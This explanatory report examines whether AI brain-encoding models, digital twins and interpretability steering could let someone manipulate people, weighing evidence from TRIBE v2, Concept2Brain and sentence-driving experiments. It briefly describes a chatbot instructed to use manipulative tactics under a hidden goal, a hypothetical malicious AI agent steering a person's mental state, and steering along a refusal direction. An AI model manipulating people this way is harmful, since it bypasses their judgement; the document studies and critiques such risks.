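# Can findings about machine cognition be used to manipulate people?

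## What is the worry, and what do its terms mean?

Researchers now use AI models to predict how people respond to what they see, hear and read. Other researchers study the models and can work out part of what happens inside one as it produces an answer. The worry is that someone could use either kind of finding to change what people believe or do, especially in ways that bypass their judgement. "Machine cognition" here means the way an AI model represents information and gets from an input to an output. The term doesn't imply that models are conscious, and the worry doesn't depend on whether they are.

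A case from 2026 shows how close research can seem to manipulation. In March, Meta released TRIBE v2, a model that predicts the brain activity of a person watching a video or listening to speech. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) presents it as a way for neuroscientists and clinical researchers to test ideas without scanning a volunteer each time, and the licence excludes commercial use. Within two weeks The Keyword, a marketing newsletter, had raised the possibility of using it to judge advertisements before any audience sees them. A public web tool, *Ad Brain Scorer*, now does roughly that by running an uploaded advertisement through TRIBE v2 and returning seven scores with names like "Emotional Engagement" and "Reward & Motivation". Its developer adds that these are computational predictions, not measurements of a brain. None of this shows that anyone has been manipulated, but it raises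 the question of what would have to be true for such scores to give an advertiser, or someone with worse intentions, real power over an audience.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, as most research on AI uses the word, means changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication. Giving reasons that the person can inspect counts, and so does flattery. Manipulation is the part of persuasion that bypasses or subverts the person's reasoning, for example by deceiving them or by playing on a known weakness. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, draw the boundary by visibility. Rational persuasion works in the open, through argument and evidence, and someone who has changed their mind because of it can say how and why. Manipulation works covertly, and its target, on looking back, cannot account for their own motives.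 Deception is manipulation by means of a false belief. (Some writers keep the word "persuasion" for the rational sort only, so two papers can disagree about whether a chatbot "persuaded" anyone without disagreeing about what happened.)

The boundary is less clear when the facts are true but selectively chosen. Suppose a fund manager writes to a saver and lists the six years in which the fund beat the market. Every figure is right and the saver can check each one, so on one reading the letter offers evidence. But it leaves out the nine years in which the fund lagged, and it persuades mainly because of this omission, which the saver doesn't see. If the saver concludes that the fund usually beats the market, the manager has created a false belief using only true statements. Jones and Bergen concede that there may be no bright line in cases like this. The judgment also depends on the setting.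 A barrister selects facts just as ruthlessly, but the jury knows which side she represents and will hear from the other side.

The same difficulty arises in designing experiments. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a Google DeepMind chatbot could shift the views of 10,101 participants on policy, finance and health. One version of the chatbot was instructed to use manipulative tactics. Another had a hidden goal but was told not to invent misinformation or deceive. The comparison group turned over information cards instead of talking to a chatbot, but the researchers had also picked those cards to favour one option, so the baseline included one-sided selection. They called their measure of changed minds "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because a participant may change position in response to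 a trick or a good argument. An experiment that records only participants' positions before and after cannot distinguish the two.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm lies in the attempt to get round someone's reasoning, whether or not it succeeds. Outcome harm occurs when the person ends up worse off. If the saver does well out of the fund, there is no outcome harm, so anyone who still objects to the letter is objecting to the process. The European Union's AI Act gives more weight to outcomes, since it bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

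Selective truth matters more than usual here because a predictive model would be good at selecting which truths to tell. Given a thousand accurate statements about a candidate, such a model might pick out the five that move a particular reader most. Nothing in the resulting message would be false. Whether it was manipulative would depend on why those five statements worked. They could have answered a doubt the reader really had or played on a fear, and a score for predicted effect does not distinguish the two.

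### What researchers can see inside a model

A language model breaks text into short pieces, roughly words or parts of words, and represents each piece as a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in, and after the last layer the model uses the numbers to predict which piece of text comes next. The numbers in between are the model's internal activity, or activations, and whoever runs the model can record all of them. Brain researchers have nothing comparable. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity only indirectly, through blood oxygen, and divides the brain into voxels, small cubes of tissue that each hold a great many neurons.

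Complete access to a model's numbers is not enough to understand them. Interpretability research studies what the network's activity represents and how it produces the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single unit in the network often responds to several unrelated concepts, which limits what researchers can learn by reading units one at a time. They look instead for features, which are patterns across many units that track one concept and change the model's behaviour when someone strengthens or weakens them.

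Three tools recur in this work. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from the model's activity, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activity while it runs. In the simplest version, researchers find a direction *v* associated with some trait and replace the activity *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength of the change. Barez and colleagues cite work that found such a direction for refusal, where pushing the activity one way makes the model more likely to decline a request and pushing it the other way makes the model less likely to. A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits the activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can then examine what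 each feature responds to without deciding beforehand what to look for.

It is uncertain how much control these findings give. Barez and colleagues warn that confirming a mechanism through experiments does not automatically bring reliable control of the behaviour, and that an intervention that works in one model may fail in another. All of the findings so far are about machines.

### Three routes to people

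What can be called the surrogate route uses a surrogate model, which is any model of a person or group on which someone can try messages or actions first. TRIBE v2 could serve as a surrogate for the brain because it is an encoding model, meaning that it predicts brain activity from the text, sound or images a person receives. A language model that answers questions as a given type of voter would is also a surrogate. Jones and Bergen describe digital focus groups along these lines, on which a campaign could test its messages. A digital twin is a surrogate that imitates one particular individual, based on data about them. It would allow very close personalisation, which means fitting a message to what the sender knows about its recipient. Meta also calls TRIBE v2 a "digital twin", but more loosely, since without extra data on a given person the model predicts something like an average viewer's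 response.

In the shared-weakness route, researchers might find that a certain way of framing a question reliably makes language models err, and work out why from the models' internal activity. If human minds share the mechanism, the same framing should work on people. There is some reason to take this seriously. In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, the paper behind TRIBE v2, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) point to growing evidence that deep networks and the primate brain come to organise what they perceive in similar ways. TRIBE v2 depends on this similarity, since it learns to predict the brain's response from the internal activity of existing AI models for video, sound and language. However, two systems that sort pictures of faces and houses in the same way can still make quite different mistakes about an argument.

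Another route is the better-persuader route, in which someone reads or steers a model's internals so that the model itself argues more effectively or keeps better track of its listener. *I understand your perspective* (2026), a study of why language models persuade people, acknowledges that developers could use its findings to train models that are more persuasive to specific target groups. The concern is similar, though it involves training rather than steering. This is a case of dual use, where research can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, attributes dual-use risks to interpretability techniques in general, but its examples, such as stronger attacks on the models themselves, are not closely related to persuasion.

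Evidence for one route is only weak evidence for the others. Even a perfect predictor of brain activity would not show that steering makes a chatbot more convincing. If steering did have that effect, it would not depend on any similarity between networks and brains.

### The chain that the surrogate route needs

The surrogate route has the most moving parts. For it to give someone power over real people, five things have to hold.

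1. Accurate prediction. The surrogate must be right about the people in question, and about the kind of material the persuader wants to send them. Success with feature films does not guarantee success with fifteen-second advertisements.
2. Content designed from the prediction. Someone must use the predictions to write or select material that scores higher than what they would have produced anyway. A low score for a finished advertisement is of little help if nobody can tell how to raise it.
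3. Transfer, the case in which something that works on a model also works on people. A search for the highest score tends to find the surrogate's errors along with its insights, so the winning message may simply be the one that the model overrates most.
4. A change in belief or action. A brain response is not a purchase, and a simulated survey answer is not a vote. d'Ascoli and colleagues list it among the more fundamental limitations of TRIBE v2 that it treats the brain as a passive observer and does not model behaviour.
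5. Uplift, meaning how much a tool improves a misuser's results over what they could do without it.

The route fails if any one of its five links breaks. Uplift is the easiest link to forget, because a tool can pass every earlier test and still be of no use to a manipulator who has a cheaper method. Advertisers, for example, already use A/B testing, in which they show two versions of a message to real audiences and keep the one that gets more clicks. This measures the behaviour they care about in the people they care about, so it needs no surrogate. Jones and Bergen raise a broader doubt. Advertisers, campaigns and governments have long refined persuasion, and AI might add very little to their best work, or the two sides of a dispute might both use it and cancel each other out.

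A surrogate is useful where live trials are slow, expensive, conspicuous or impossible. addBrains, a service that offers predicted brain responses to advertisements, promotes its convenience with the line "No lab. No participants. No waiting." That is a modest advantage in advertising, where live tests are neither difficult nor dangerous. The case of a single target is more troubling, because an accurate twin of a judge would let someone try two hundred letters and send the real judge only the best, which nobody can do by testing on the judge directly.

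The other two routes have fewer steps. A shared weakness still has to transfer from models to people, but exploiting it doesn't require predicting a particular person. For the better-persuader route, experimenters can skip surrogates and let people talk to steered and unsteered versions of the same model. Both routes must still change what someone believes or does, and must work better than easier methods.

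### The worry in print

Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026) give one of the most explicit published statements of the worry about modelling a single target in *Cognitive Digital Twins*. They define a cognitive digital twin as a model of a specific person's mental states, dispositions or processes that is kept up to date with new data and predicts or simulates the person's thinking or acts on their behalf. A "shadow twin" is one built without the person's knowledge or meaningful consent, from sources such as platform logs, purchased data and workplace monitoring. The uses they foresee include predicting vulnerability, testing persuasion strategies and choosing when to intervene. Their main illustration is Diego, a patient whose clinic tests wordings on a model of him before his therapist speaks to him. A platform could use the same predictions that help the therapist avoid shaming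 him to choose the message that exploits him best. They conclude that regulators should treat dual use as "a default condition, not an exceptional misuse case", and that a very accurate model of someone's vulnerabilities may be more dangerous because it is accurate.

Diego is invented. The paper is a work of ethics and policy built around near-future hypotheticals, with no measurements on people. Bonagiri and colleagues call their term "slightly speculative", though they insist that the trajectory is not. They have a point about the ingredients, since software already infers mental states from the way people use their phones, and researchers already build language-model agents that imitate individuals. They do not test whether a twin assembled from such parts could change anyone's mind. They make a good case that someone would want to attempt the first two links of the chain, but they largely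 assume that the next two hold.

Bagley and Khoshnan (2025), in *Approximating the Mathematical Structure of Psychodynamics*, give the idea a mathematical form. They describe a person's mental state as a matrix ρ, and treat each question or other stimulus as something that both draws out an answer and alters the state. (The probability rules come from quantum mechanics, because these fit some oddities of human judgement better than classical ones do. They make no claim that the brain is a quantum device.) An observer wants to learn the parameters Θ that govern how this particular person's state shifts. The observer begins with the pattern found across a population, asks a question, updates the estimate by Bayes' rule, and chooses as the next question the one with the largest expected information gain:

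EIG = *H*(Θ now) − expected *H*(Θ after the answer),

where *H* measures the remaining uncertainty. A malicious AI agent would go through the same steps and then solve a second problem, namely which sequence of stimuli would move the person's state to the one it wants. Bagley and Khoshnan expect the results to resemble political messaging or advertising more than brainwashing. Their proposal is a good deal further from practice than the shadow twin. They ran no experiment, and they postpone the full analysis of the attack to later work. The inference also assumes a person who answers truthfully, which someone who suspects manipulation has every reason not to do.

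## How well do AI models predict activity in the human brain?

The surrogate route starts with accurate prediction. Researchers use encoding models to test how accurately brain activity can be predicted, and the basic method is older and simpler than TRIBE v2.

### How an encoding model works

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used fMRI recordings of 49 English speakers listening to a 94-minute audiobook of *The Little Prince*, with one brain image taken every two seconds. Yang and colleagues ran the book's text through a language model and recorded the model's internal activity as lists of numbers. The blood-oxygen signal that fMRI measures peaks about five seconds after its cause, so an encoding model has to pair each brain image with the numbers for words heard a few seconds earlier.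 The encoding model then learns how the numbers relate to the images.

The usual method is ridge regression, a linear regression that discourages large weights. Suppose *X* has a row for each image and a column for each number taken from the language model, and *y* lists the activity of one voxel in each image. Ridge regression finds the weights *w* that minimise

‖*y* − *Xw*‖² + λ‖*w*‖²,

and the solution is

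*w* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + λ*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*y*.

The first term is the prediction error. The second is the penalty on large weights, and researchers choose its strength λ by trying several values on data they have set aside. They repeat the fit for every voxel and leave the language model unchanged. The penalty matters because there are often more columns than rows. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed an experiment in which people read 384 sentences. The language model GPT-2 XL represents each sentence with 1,600 numbers, so a regression with no penalty could fit all 384 responses perfectly, including the noise, and then predict the response to a new sentence badly.

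Researchers score the result by predicting activity for a part of the story that was not used in the fitting and correlating the prediction with the measurement. The correlation *r* is 1 when the two rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 when they are unrelated. Its square is the share of the signal's variance that the prediction accounts for, so *r* = 0.4 means 16%. If both signals follow a bell curve, a prediction with *r* = 0.4 correctly identifies which of two random moments in the story had more activity in the voxel about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

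No model could account for all of the other 84%, because fMRI also picks up head movements, heartbeats and stray thoughts. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, which *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) defines as the highest score achievable given the reliability of the brain data. Many papers divide the raw score by this ceiling. A raw score of 0.2 under a ceiling of 0.5 becomes 0.4, so the same model can look twice as good depending on which figure a paper reports. One method of estimating the ceiling, used in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025), measures how well other people's responses predict a given person's. This is reasonable for studying what brains have in common, but it counts everything peculiar to the individual as noise, and someone trying to persuade that individual might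 care about those peculiarities.

### Early results

In 2008, researchers were already predicting the brain activity associated with individual nouns. Language models made such predictions much more accurate. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models on three datasets and found that GPT-2 XL accounted for 100% of the explainable variance in one of them. They took this as a sign that the brain, like GPT-2, may be built to predict the next word. *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2023) then confirmed, in 304 people listening to short stories, that language-model activity maps linearly onto brain responses.

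The 100% figure has not held up well. Feghhi and colleagues traced much of it to Schrimpf's team shuffling the sentences before dividing the data, which put sentences from the same passage in both the training set and the test set. Brain images taken close together in time resemble each other whatever the person is reading. Feghhi and colleagues built a model that used only information about which sentences were neighbours, and none about language. On the shuffled data, it beat GPT-2 XL. It also accounted for 81.5% of what GPT-2 XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in the other. When they kept whole passages together, the ranking of GPT-2 XL's layers reversed. Anyone selling brain predictions could make the same mistake, and a buyer who saw only the score couldn't detect it.

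### TRIBE v2

d'Ascoli and colleagues avoided this error by testing TRIBE v2 on films and stories that were not in its training data. They also removed slow drifts from the brain signal, having found that the model could exploit them to inflate its score.

TRIBE v2 takes its inputs from three existing models, which are not trained further. Llama 3.2 processes each word of the transcript along with the 1,024 words before it, Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0 processes the sound, and V-JEPA 2 processes the video in four-second stretches. TRIBE v2 merges their outputs into a list of 1,152 numbers for every half second of material. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, combines these lists across 100-second windows. A final layer, with separate weights for each person in the training data, converts the result into predicted activity at 20,484 points on the surface of the brain and in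 8,802 voxels below it. In a tenth of training cases, d'Ascoli and colleagues replaced those weights with a shared "unseen subject" layer, which lets the model make predictions for people it has no scans of.

The full dataset contains 1,117.7 hours of fMRI from 720 people. D'Ascoli and colleagues trained their model on 451.6 hours from only 25 of them, because they wanted participants who had each spent a long time in the scanner. They tested it on the other 695, most of whom had spent an hour or two there.

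For each test dataset, d'Ascoli and colleagues averaged the participants' responses to the same material and correlated the average with TRIBE v2's prediction. The correlation was near 0.4 on the best dataset, from the Human Connectome Project. They also correlated each participant's own scan with the group average, and the median participant's correlation was about half the model's. TRIBE v2 therefore matched the group's response better than a typical participant's scan did. The single scan is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it contains a lot of noise that averaging removes, while the model's output is smooth to begin with. But someone choosing between two trailers for a mass audience needs to know the group's response, and TRIBE v2 can estimate it without a scanner.

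The model also reproduced several classic laboratory findings. When d'Ascoli and colleagues gave it flashed images of faces, places, bodies and written words, predicted activity rose in the regions that neuroscientists associate with each. When they contrasted sentences about emotional pain with sentences about physical pain, the predicted difference appeared in the temporo-parietal junction and the middle temporal gyrus, as expected.

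More data would help. In the dataset with the most scanning per person, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the hours of training data, with no sign of levelling off. At that rate, each doubling of the data brings the same gain, so going from 20 to 40 hours per person improves accuracy only as much as going from 10 to 20.

### Predicting one person

An average response is of limited use against a single target. The most relevant result concerns fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing model on a small amount of new data. d'Ascoli and colleagues fine-tuned the model with one pass through half of each test participant's recordings, at most an hour, and tested it on the rest. Scores rose in every dataset and were two to four times as high as those of a linear model trained from scratch on the same person. Part of that ratio probably reflects how poorly any model does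 when it has only an hour of data to learn from. Still, a general model plus an hour of personal data works much better than the personal data alone, so digital twins would probably need little data from each person.

But the hour has to be spent in an fMRI scanner, because fine-tuning needs the person's brain responses to known material. A browsing history or a stack of emails isn't enough. Anyone collecting such data would probably need the target's cooperation. The resulting accuracy would also be modest. An earlier version of TRIBE won the Algonauts 2025 competition, ahead of 262 other teams, with a mean correlation of 0.21 across four people. That is less than 5% of the variance, even though each of the four had spent more than 60 hours in the scanner.

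*When Model Complexity Matters in Cross-Subject Naturalistic fMRI Prediction* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compares eight predictors of brain activity on people outside the training data. Three predictors, including a version of TRIBE v2 that the team retrained from scratch, received only the film or video. The other five also received the person's last eight brain images. A plain ridge regression with access to these images beat all three film-only predictors on every dataset, as long as new images arrived at least every four to seven seconds, depending on the dataset. It did almost as well without the film. Some of this advantage is trivial, since blood oxygen changes slowly and the next image will look much like the last. Still, the result means that much of what is predictable about one person's brain activity depends on a live recording, which a persuader at a distance doesn't have.

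Zhao and colleagues also found that prediction tended to work best in brain regions where different people responded alike. Personalisation depends on differences between readers, so it needs accurate prediction where their responses differ.

### Where the predictions fail

TRIBE v2 has some surprising gaps, even for the average brain. In early visual areas, neighbouring patches of brain respond to neighbouring points in the field of view, and the left half of the view maps to the right side of the brain. The auditory cortex has a similar map of tones, from low to high. In *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, Strawa (2026) looked for these maps by running TRIBE v2 on rotating checkerboard wedges, expanding rings, moving dots and tone sweeps. Strawa first confirmed that the method could recover maps planted in simulated data.

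TRIBE v2's predictions contained neither a usable map of the visual field nor a map of tones. The preferred tones across the auditory areas spanned only 0.14 octaves, against 2 octaves in the simulated data. The predictions were good for motion. Of the 1% of points that responded most strongly to movement, 22% lay in MT+, a motion area that covers 0.42% of the cortex. This figure fell to 10.7% when Strawa removed a silent audio track, which ought to have made no difference. The visual map is missing because TRIBE v2 averages the video features over the whole frame, which discards most information about position. No similar explanation accounts for the missing tone map. Strawa did not resolve one result, a partial map of distance from the centre of gaze that appeared or disappeared depending on the shape of the rings. An advertiser would therefore learn little from the model about where on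 the screen to put a logo, though it might help them decide whether the logo should move.

Nasirzadeh Orang and While (2026), in *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?*, tested the model on material much further from film. An earlier study had scanned 20 people as they answered questions about data in bubble charts and three-dimensional surface charts. Nasirzadeh Orang and While turned the same charts into three-second silent videos and checked which type produced the stronger predicted response in each region. The direction of the difference matched the human result in 11 of 14 regions. Guessing would match at least that many about 3% of the time if the regions were independent, which they are not. Agreement was mostly in visual areas, and the predicted differences in frontal areas were among the smallest. The model had no question to answer, which may explain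 the weak frontal response. The missing task less easily explains why the model got one parietal region wrong in both experiments. They compared only directions because the model gives a single fixed response, with no variation between people to measure an effect against. Processing 120 images took only about an hour of computing.

A weakness in handling sentences could matter more for persuasion than a weakness in handling charts. In *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) scanned 30 people as they read 108 sentences. Many of the sentences reused the same words in different roles, such as "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and a version in which the director brought the cameraman to the equipment. For each pair of sentences, Fodor and colleagues measured how similar the brain patterns were and how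 similar a model's representations were, then correlated the two sets of similarities.

Across all 5,778 pairs, language models did about as well as a crude average of word meanings. On the 918 pairs with heavily overlapping vocabulary, they correlated with the brain at −0.045 on average, compared with −0.204 for the word average and 0.070 for a hybrid model that explicitly marked who did what to whom. The negative values arise because the language models represented sentences with swapped roles as nearly the same, while the brain patterns differed. All of these correlations are small, and it is unclear why people's own ratings of how similar the sentences were had almost no correlation with the brain patterns on these pairs. Language models do have the information about roles. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the pairs, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with the human ones. The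 models' internal activity seems to arrange this information differently from the brain. An encoding model built on that activity might predict much the same response to "the senator accused the banker" and "the banker accused the senator", which would be a serious fault in a tool for testing political messages.

None of these tests concerns what people do afterwards. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026) reports one that does, and its title states the result.

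### Predicting brain waves

fMRI is too slow to follow a response that lasts a fraction of a second. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages on the scalp and can follow changes from one millisecond to the next, though it locates them poorly. Concept2Brain, which Santos-Mayo, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) presented in *Concept2Brain*, predicts EEG from a picture or a piece of text. Its training data came from 88 people who looked at 360 photographs, a third of them pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. The volunteers were university students earning course credit, according to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists built an AI called "Concept2Brain" that simulates human brain waves*.

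One part of the system is a network that learned to compress each EEG recording into 256 numbers and to rebuild the recording from those numbers and a label for the participant. To represent the pictures, Santos-Mayo and colleagues used CLIP, an OpenAI model that puts pictures and text in a common format. The other part is a network that translates CLIP's representation of a picture into the 256 numbers. The first network then uses them to produce the brain wave for any of the 88 "virtual participants". Each virtual participant imitates one of the original volunteers, so adding a new person requires recordings of that person.

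Real and synthetic signals correlated at 0.64 on the pictures from the original experiments. The correlation was also above 0.6 for most pictures that Santos-Mayo and colleagues had kept out of training. These scores are not comparable with TRIBE v2's, which are much lower. EEG responses to photographs share a typical shape whatever the photograph shows, and a good part of a model's score comes from reproducing that shape. Predicting how responses differ between pictures is harder. Santos-Mayo and colleagues tested this on 1,078 new pictures, using a late wave that tends to be larger for emotional images. The size of the predicted wave correlated at 0.23 with people's ratings of how arousing the pictures were, which accounts for about 5% of the variance. They note that real recordings show a medium-sized link of the same kind.

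Santos-Mayo and colleagues also gave Concept2Brain two statements about climate change, one stressing harmful consequences and the other ways of limiting them. The virtual participants responded more strongly to the harmful consequences. A campaign would want to compare messages in much the same way, and anyone can use the tool on the web. But the researchers tested neither statement on real people, and they advise particular caution with text because the model learned only from pictures. The result also fits earlier findings that bad news draws more attention, so a campaign manager could have guessed it without the model.

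### Shared mechanism or shared information?

An encoding model can predict brain activity well because the AI model and the brain work in a similar way, or only because both carry information about the same thing. The number of people wearing coats on a street predicts how much gas the houses there use because both depend on the temperature, even though coats and boilers share no mechanism.

Several findings support a shared mechanism in models and brains. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) found that language models with higher scores on standard tests also resembled the brain more, with a correlation of 0.89 across models, and described this as a form of convergent evolution. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) found that a model's early layers best match brain activity soon after a word begins, while deeper layers match later activity. *Shared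 functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* found that individual attention heads, the components that move information between words, predict activity in particular brain regions. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) comes closest to an experiment. It describes models trained to predict brain activity badly while still predicting text well. These models became worse at linguistic tasks, especially those involving meaning and grammar, which suggests that the features that match the brain contribute to the model's performance. But the training may simply have removed information about meaning and grammar, which any system needs for those tasks, whether or not it works like a brain.

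The case for shared information depends on how much of the match between models and brains simple features can explain. Feghhi and colleagues found that sentence length and position fully explained why even an untrained GPT-2 XL predicts brain activity. For the trained model, adding a fixed representation of each word's meaning explained most of the rest, and context contributed a little more. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, showed that the parts of a language model that best predict upcoming words are not the parts that best match the brain. They argue that language models fit brain data because the models capture many kinds of linguistic features. That would also explain the correlation of 0.89, since a better language model captures more of these features.

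Timing can be similarly misleading. Researchers had found that a word's features predict brain activity before the listener hears the word, and concluded that the brain must be anticipating it. *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (Antonello, 2026) describes how Schönmann and colleagues found the same effect in systems that make no predictions, such as a plain representation of the current sound. Neighbouring words carry information about each other, as "Statue of" does about "Liberty", so a response to the current word looks like a prediction of the next one.

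In their study of *The Little Prince*, Yang and colleagues found that the brain regions a model predicts hardly change from one layer to another, in English, Mandarin or French. Representations that take account of context also did not consistently predict better than fixed word meanings. These results fit poorly with the idea that layers correspond to stages of processing in the brain, although brain images taken two seconds apart could easily miss a sequence of stages that occurs within a single word. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports that no model passed any of four strict tests of alignment. But only 35 of its 414 comparisons showed even a positive raw correlation, so the models mostly failed at the basic prediction that other studies achieve routinely. Their failure therefore reveals little about why prediction works in those studies.

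Shared information seems to explain most of the scores, and the match between the order of model layers and the order of brain responses is still the best evidence for anything beyond that. Film studies have the same problem. Zhao and colleagues' version of TRIBE v2 improved by only 13% on the Human Connectome Project films when they replaced raw pixels with V-JEPA 2's features. The test participants had watched the same films as the training participants, so the model could do well just by matching each moment in the film to the usual response. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of models that build brain activity up from its biology, recommends using TRIBE v2 and similar models to complement the biological ones, since TRIBE-style models do not directly explain how the activity comes about.

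These results give little support to the shared-weakness route, which needs a common mechanism. The surrogate route can work without one as long as the messages resemble the material the model learned from. Coats predict gas use from one winter to the next because people use more of both in cold weather, but handing out free coats would not raise gas bills. Writing messages specifically to raise a predicted brain response may fail for the same reason.

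## Can content designed with a model change brain activity or perception?

To test directly whether an encoding model works as a design tool, researchers use it to choose or create new content, show that content to people, and measure whether their responses change as predicted. Neuroscientists have done this with sentences, stories and pictures. Other researchers have run a similar test on perception, using images computed to fool machine vision.

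### Choosing sentences

*Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) is the early landmark for language. The researchers studied the language network, a set of frontal and temporal regions, mainly in the left half of the brain, that respond to language far more than to other input. Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in an fMRI scanner. For each sentence, the researchers averaged activity across the whole left-hemisphere network and the five readers. They then fitted an encoding model to predict this average from the internal activity of GPT-2 XL. On sentences not used in the fitting, its predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.38, against a noise ceiling (the highest correlation the noisy measurements allow) of 0.56.

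They then ran the model on about 1.8 million sentences from existing collections of text and kept the 250 with the highest predicted response ("drive" sentences) and the 250 with the lowest ("suppress" sentences). Three new people read these mixed in with the original 1,000. Compared with the original sentences, the drive sentences produced a response 85.7% higher and the suppress sentences one 97.5% lower. The two shifts were nearly equal when measured in standard deviations, at 0.27 and 0.29. Four more people read the sentences in blocks of a single type, a more traditional design. The effects went in the same directions but were smaller, with an increase of 12.9% and a decrease of 56.6%. The percentages therefore depend a good deal on how the experiment presents the sentences, and quoting only the 85.7% would overstate the control achieved.

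The basic result is solid for such a small study. The shuffling error that Feghhi and colleagues identified can't explain success with new sentences in new people. Predicted and measured responses correlated at 0.43 across all 1,500 sentences, against a noise ceiling that Tuckute and colleagues put at 0.62, even though the predictions for the chosen sentences went well beyond the range of the original 1,000.

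The sentences selected using the model would not be very useful to a persuader. One drive sentence was "Turin loves me not, nor will," while a typical suppress sentence was "We were sitting on the couch." To learn how the two groups differed, the researchers had thousands of online participants rate the sentences on ten properties, and used GPT-2 XL to calculate how improbable each sentence was. They concluded that surprise and well-formedness mattered most. Less probable sentences produced more activity, with a correlation of about 0.3, and so did sentences that people rated as less grammatical or less plausible, but only up to a point. Activity was highest for sentences of middling grammaticality and lower for both word salad and easy prose. The network seems to respond most to text that resembles language but is hard to process.

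Sentences that people found unusual or hard to picture also produced more activity, while positive ones produced slightly less. A sentence's level of excitement made no detectable difference after controlling for surprise. A copywriter who used this model to maximise activity would therefore produce awkward, slightly broken English. Readers' language networks would be more active, probably because the text was harder to read, but there is no reason to think it would be more convincing.

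Tuckute and colleagues also tried creating sentences instead of picking them. They altered random sentences step by step to raise or lower the predicted brain activity. In two people, the sentences meant to raise activity increased it by 57%, but those meant to lower it failed. Many of the sentences that failed resembled lists of words, which were absent from the encoding model's training data.

### Writing stories from an explanation

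One way to avoid that problem is to have a language model write ordinary prose. Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024) did this in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* by first describing the encoding model in words. Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments* reports that *Nature Neuroscience* has accepted the paper.

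Three people had each listened to 20 hours of stories in the scanner, and the team used the scans to build an encoding model for every voxel. For a chosen voxel, the team ran a large catalogue of one- to three-word phrases through the model and collected those with the highest predicted response. GPT-4 summarised the phrases' common theme in a word or two, such as "food preparation", then wrote stories in which each paragraph focused on a different voxel's theme. The same three people read the stories in the scanner, and the team compared each voxel's activity during its own paragraph with its activity during the other paragraphs.

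The team tested 51 voxels, 17 in each person. Of these, 41 became more active during their own paragraphs, and the average change across all 51 was a rise of 0.198 standard deviations. If the signal follows a bell curve, a voxel would be more active at a random moment in its own paragraph than at a random moment elsewhere about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the paragraph had no effect. The largest rise the method could have produced was also modest. Antonello and colleagues estimated it at 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations for most voxels, after allowing for noise in the scans and errors in the encoding model. That estimate depends on how the team treated the encoding model's most extreme predictions, so the average rise of 0.26 standard deviations in the participant with the most data was anywhere from 28% to 49% of the maximum.

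The 51 voxels were also favourable cases. The team began with 500 well-predicted voxels per person and built two encoding models for each from different language models. It kept the 40 on which the two models agreed best, and picked 17 of those by hand for variety. Results still varied widely. In the participant with the most data, a voxel labelled "measurements" rose by 0.79 and the "food preparation" voxel by 0.60, while those labelled "emotion" and "surprise" fell slightly. (Another, labelled "emotional expression", rose by 0.41.)

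The method can be selective. Three brain regions that respond to places do so similarly enough that stories written for any one also activated the other two. For one participant, Antonello and colleagues looked for explanations that would raise activity in one region while keeping it low in the others. They succeeded for two of the three. Names of locations drove the retrosplenial cortex, and descriptions of unappetising food drove the parahippocampal place area. Text about directions and spatial positions, meant for the occipital place area, still drove all three. The team also tried to separate five parts of the language network, but found no stories that could drive one part while suppressing the others. The limit on control may therefore lie partly in the brain, since no text can separate two regions that respond to the same things.

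The team also tried steering the language model Llama 3. As it wrote, they pushed its internal activity towards whatever the encoding model associated with a strong response in the target region. A well-chosen strength raised the predicted response for one participant. Steering failed for another because the method relied on peculiarities of Llama 3 that a second encoding model didn't share. Pushing too hard made Llama 3 repeat the same text. Even the best steered stories had much lower predicted responses than stories generated from a plain written instruction. This comparison used only predicted responses, so it isn't known how the steered stories would have done in the scanner. In a more ambitious test, the team ran a brain-decoding algorithm on an invented checkerboard pattern of activity, as though it came from a real brain, and had a participant read the resulting text in the scanner.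 The text rambled, and the checkerboard did not reliably appear in the participant's brain activity.

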